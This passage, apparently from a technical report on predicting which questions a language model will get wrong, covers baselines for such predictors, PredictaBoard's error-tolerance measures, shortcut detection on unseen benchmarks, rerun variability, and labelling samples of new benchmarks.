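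In one task, two models had to give the catalogue codes of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an invented code. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor given only the codes in each answer reached an AUROC of 0.983. Adding hidden states to the full baseline raised its score by only 0.002. On multiple-choice questions, where the baseline was weaker, hidden states added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B.

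The same comparison would work for predictors that see only the question. An operator could train one on length and format, train another on those features plus the embedding, and report the difference on withheld benchmarks.

For routers, the choice of baseline can make a small gain look large. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies from Li and colleagues' comparison of routers:

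| How the router chooses a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79% |
| RouterDC | 61.33% |
| Best single model | 68.01% |
| GraphRouter | 70.29% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88% |
| Avengers | 71.94% |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.10% |
| Best model for each question, in hindsight | 91.64% |

Avengers is 23 points better than random choice but only 4 points better than always using the best single model, while RouterDC is almost 7 points worse than that model.

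The best single model can depend on how the models are ranked. Lee ranked 14 models in ten ways, for instance by counting only answers that were right in both runs, or by looking at one language at a time. Five different models came first at least once. An operator should therefore choose the scoring rule and the best single model before looking at the test results.

### Accepting questions at a tolerated error rate

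AUROC and calibration error don't directly measure how many questions a model can safely answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues released *PredictaBoard* in February 2025 to measure this. It scores each subject model together with a predictor, because a model that always fails would be perfectly predictable but useless. Predictors may use the numbers a model computes while processing a question, but not its answers.

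The collection has results for 41 language models on 11,383 MMLU-Pro questions, divided into fixed training, validation and test sets. It also has results for 38 of these models (all but three versions of GPT-4o) on BIG-Bench Hard, which serves as the unseen benchmark.

The researchers combined four text representations with three classifiers, which gave 12 predictors for each model and 492 model-predictor pairs. The representations were OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Word2Vec, FastText and n-grams (short runs of words). Two of the classifiers were logistic regressions with different penalties against overfitting, and the third was XGBoost.

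Besides AUROC, *PredictaBoard* uses the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Brier scores are hard to compare between models. A constant prediction of 0.75 for a model with 75% accuracy scores 0.19, while a constant 0.5 for a model with 50% accuracy scores 0.25, although neither constant distinguishes one question from another. Winkler's score corrects for this by giving 0 to a constant prediction of the model's accuracy and 1 to perfect predictions. It penalises overconfidence heavily. For a model with 75% accuracy, a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.84 if the model succeeds and −3.96 if it fails.

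The main measure is the share of questions an operator can accept while keeping errors among them within 5%, 10% or 20%. Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, with these invented results:

| Predicted chance of success | Questions | Correct | Error rate for this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 200 | 192 | 4% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 178 | 7.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 158 | 12% |
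| 0.6 to 0.7 | 200 | 132 | 17.5% |
| Below 0.6 | 200 | 90 | 25% |

If the threshold can move only one row at a time, the operator can accept 20% of the questions at a 5% error tolerance, 40% at a 10% tolerance, and 80% at a 20% tolerance. The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the accepted questions against the share rejected, and the area under it summarises accuracy across all thresholds in one number.

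This measure picks the best threshold using the test results, which an operator won't have in advance. Suppose the operator tolerates 10% errors and applies the threshold of 0.8 from the table to a new benchmark of 1,000 questions. The operator accepts 500 questions, but the model gets only 400 right, an error rate of 20%. A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted 150 questions with 138 right, an error rate of 8%. *PredictaBoard* would report that 15% of the questions were acceptable, even though the error rate at the operator's actual threshold was twice the tolerated rate. A stricter test would fix the threshold on old benchmarks, then report both the share accepted and the actual error rate on the new one.

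On new MMLU-Pro questions, most of the 492 pairs were close to chance, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. No text representation was consistently best, and XGBoost had the worst Winkler's scores, which suggests poor calibration. The best pairs could accept many questions at a 20% error tolerance, partly because the strongest model was right 75% of the time. The share of questions they could accept dropped sharply at a 10% tolerance, and some pairs that did well at one tolerance were outperformed at another.

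These AUROCs are much lower than the 0.805 that GloVe embeddings averaged on Zhou and colleagues' mix of 20 familiar benchmarks. The models and classifiers differ, but part of the gap probably comes from testing on a single benchmark, where recognising which benchmark a question comes from doesn't help.

Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially for calibration, and different pairs performed best. The test is demanding because a predictor trained on a single benchmark cannot learn which patterns hold across several.

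Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the most surprising results of the pair that did best at a 20% tolerance, GPT-4o with logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings. The five wrong answers with the highest predicted chance of being correct were to short questions from several subjects. The five correct answers with the lowest predicted chance were to very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. The researchers conclude that the predictor's estimates were reasonable and that the surprises were due to GPT-4o. But a predictor that relied mainly on length and subject would produce the same pattern, and ten examples are too few to rule that out. Comparing the predictor with a baseline that uses only length and format would be a better test.

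### Why an unseen benchmark can be too easy

A predictor can pass a benchmark-held-out test by using a spurious feature if the withheld benchmark has that feature too. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an image model that was meant to recognise collapsed lungs but had learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing it at another hospital wouldn't expose the problem if most patients with collapsed lungs there also had tubes.

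*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. One known shortcut is to pick a phrase close to words that also appear in the question. The researchers measured how much each model's accuracy dropped on questions where such shortcuts fail, and ranked the models by their average drop. They also checked whether the models' scores on other datasets gave a similar ranking.

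The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship) was 0.70 for new SQuAD questions. Among the unseen datasets, it was 0.75 for NewsQA but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. Testing on SearchQA and Natural Questions therefore revealed less about shortcuts than testing on new SQuAD questions. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten models, but the differences are large.

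This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. The accuracy of a model trained on SearchQA fell by an average of 16% when SQuAD's shortcuts failed, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. The average fall for a model trained on TriviaQA was 15%, yet TriviaQA was the best of the five unseen datasets at revealing shortcuts. A dataset can be a good test despite sharing shortcuts, so an operator can't judge a test just by checking whether models trained on it learn the same shortcuts.

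A good average on an unseen dataset can also hide a large group of examples on which better models do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such groups. It takes many models trained on the same data and searches the unseen dataset for examples on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy are less accurate. The researchers then check the result on models that were not used in the search.

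They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from an unseen hospital system. Over the whole set, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the new images, with a correlation of 0.86. But for a subset of 55,000 images, about 77%, the correlation was −0.60. Their one text dataset, of online comments labelled as toxic or not, also had a large subset with a negative correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples didn't show this reversal, so the method isn't just finding hard or mislabelled examples.

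Both studies concern task models, which answer questions or classify images and text. It is reasonable to infer that their results also apply to predictors of AI performance, because a predictor is also a classifier that learns from examples. However, neither study measured how often these problems affect predictors.

Even a separate score for each benchmark may not be enough. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions include a long document, and the subject model's success rate is the same with and without one. Only 4% of the success-failure pairs that AUROC compares would have documents in both questions, so the predictor could rank all of those pairs backwards and still have a high AUROC. An operator should therefore also check results separately by length, subject and format, as long as each group is large enough.

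### How much results change on a rerun

A predictor's small advantage over a baseline may be noise, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Lee's two runs used identical settings, including a temperature of 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Yet 221 of the 4,116 scored results (5.37%) changed between them, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right.

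The changes were uneven across models and subjects. No results changed for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but 32 of 294 changed for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Programming had 73 changes and arithmetic had one, although each had the same number of questions.

These changes limit how well any predictor can score. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right in each of two runs, but 27 answers change from right to wrong and 27 from wrong to right. A predictor that output 1 for each success in the first run and 0 for each failure would have an AUROC of only 0.94 on the second run.

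Lee treats accuracy differences of up to 5.37% as unresolved, a cautious rule of thumb that is based on only two runs and that Lee chose after seeing the results. It doesn't convert directly into a margin for AUROC. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. Claude Opus 5, for example, got 249 questions right in one run and 252 in the other, even though 11 of its results changed.

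It would be better to run the subject model on the test questions at least twice and compare the predictor with its baselines on each set of results. If the predictor's lead disappears or reverses from one set to another, the test hasn't shown that the predictor is better. Even a lead that appears in every set may depend on which benchmarks the operator withheld.

### When a new benchmark looks unlike the training data

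Some evidence suggests that predictors do worse on benchmarks that differ more from their training data. *JE-IRT* (2025) places questions and language models in a shared space to predict which questions each model will get right, and withholds each of ten benchmarks from training in turn. Prediction accuracy tended to fall less on benchmarks whose embeddings were similar to those of the rest, such as LogiQA and MathQA, than on less similar ones, such as PIQA and GSM8K. There were exceptions, so similarity is only a rough guide.

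Similarity is also easy to measure badly. When Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images farthest from the training data in an embedding space, they didn't find the groups on which better models did worse. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that programs trained to detect unfamiliar images can get inflated scores because they learn to recognise the particular datasets they were trained on. Training on more datasets reduced the inflation but didn't remove it. An operator should therefore use withheld benchmarks to test any check for unfamiliar questions as well.

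The most direct check is to label a sample of the new benchmark. The operator draws questions at random, runs the subject model on them, and marks the answers. This check and the steps that follow from it are recommendations.

Calibration and ranking should be checked separately because problems with them call for different responses. Suppose the predictions for 100 sampled questions average 0.80, but the model gets only 60 right. If the AUROC is 0.75, the ranking is still useful, and the operator can lower the predictions without changing their order. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, lowering the predictions would improve a forecast of the model's overall accuracy, but the predictor couldn't identify which questions the model will fail. The operator should then use the sample's success rate of 60% as the forecast and stop using the predictor to accept or reject individual questions.

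A sample of 100 labelled questions gives only rough estimates, with 95% intervals of about 0.50 to 0.70 for the success rate and 0.66 to 0.84 for the AUROC. Four times as many labels would halve the width of both intervals. Checking an acceptance threshold also requires labels, and only those on accepted questions count. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted questions is below 10%, the operator needs at least 29 of them labelled, with no errors, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. A 5% limit requires at least 59.

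A random sample may contain very few questions of an unusual kind, so the operator should look for those separately. Demand ratings can be used to find them, by picking out questions whose combination of demands is rare or absent in the training data. If 1,500 of 10,000 new questions are like this, a random sample of 100 would include about 15 of them, too few to check calibration or ranking. Until the operator has labelled more, it is safer to send those 1,500 to a person without a prediction.
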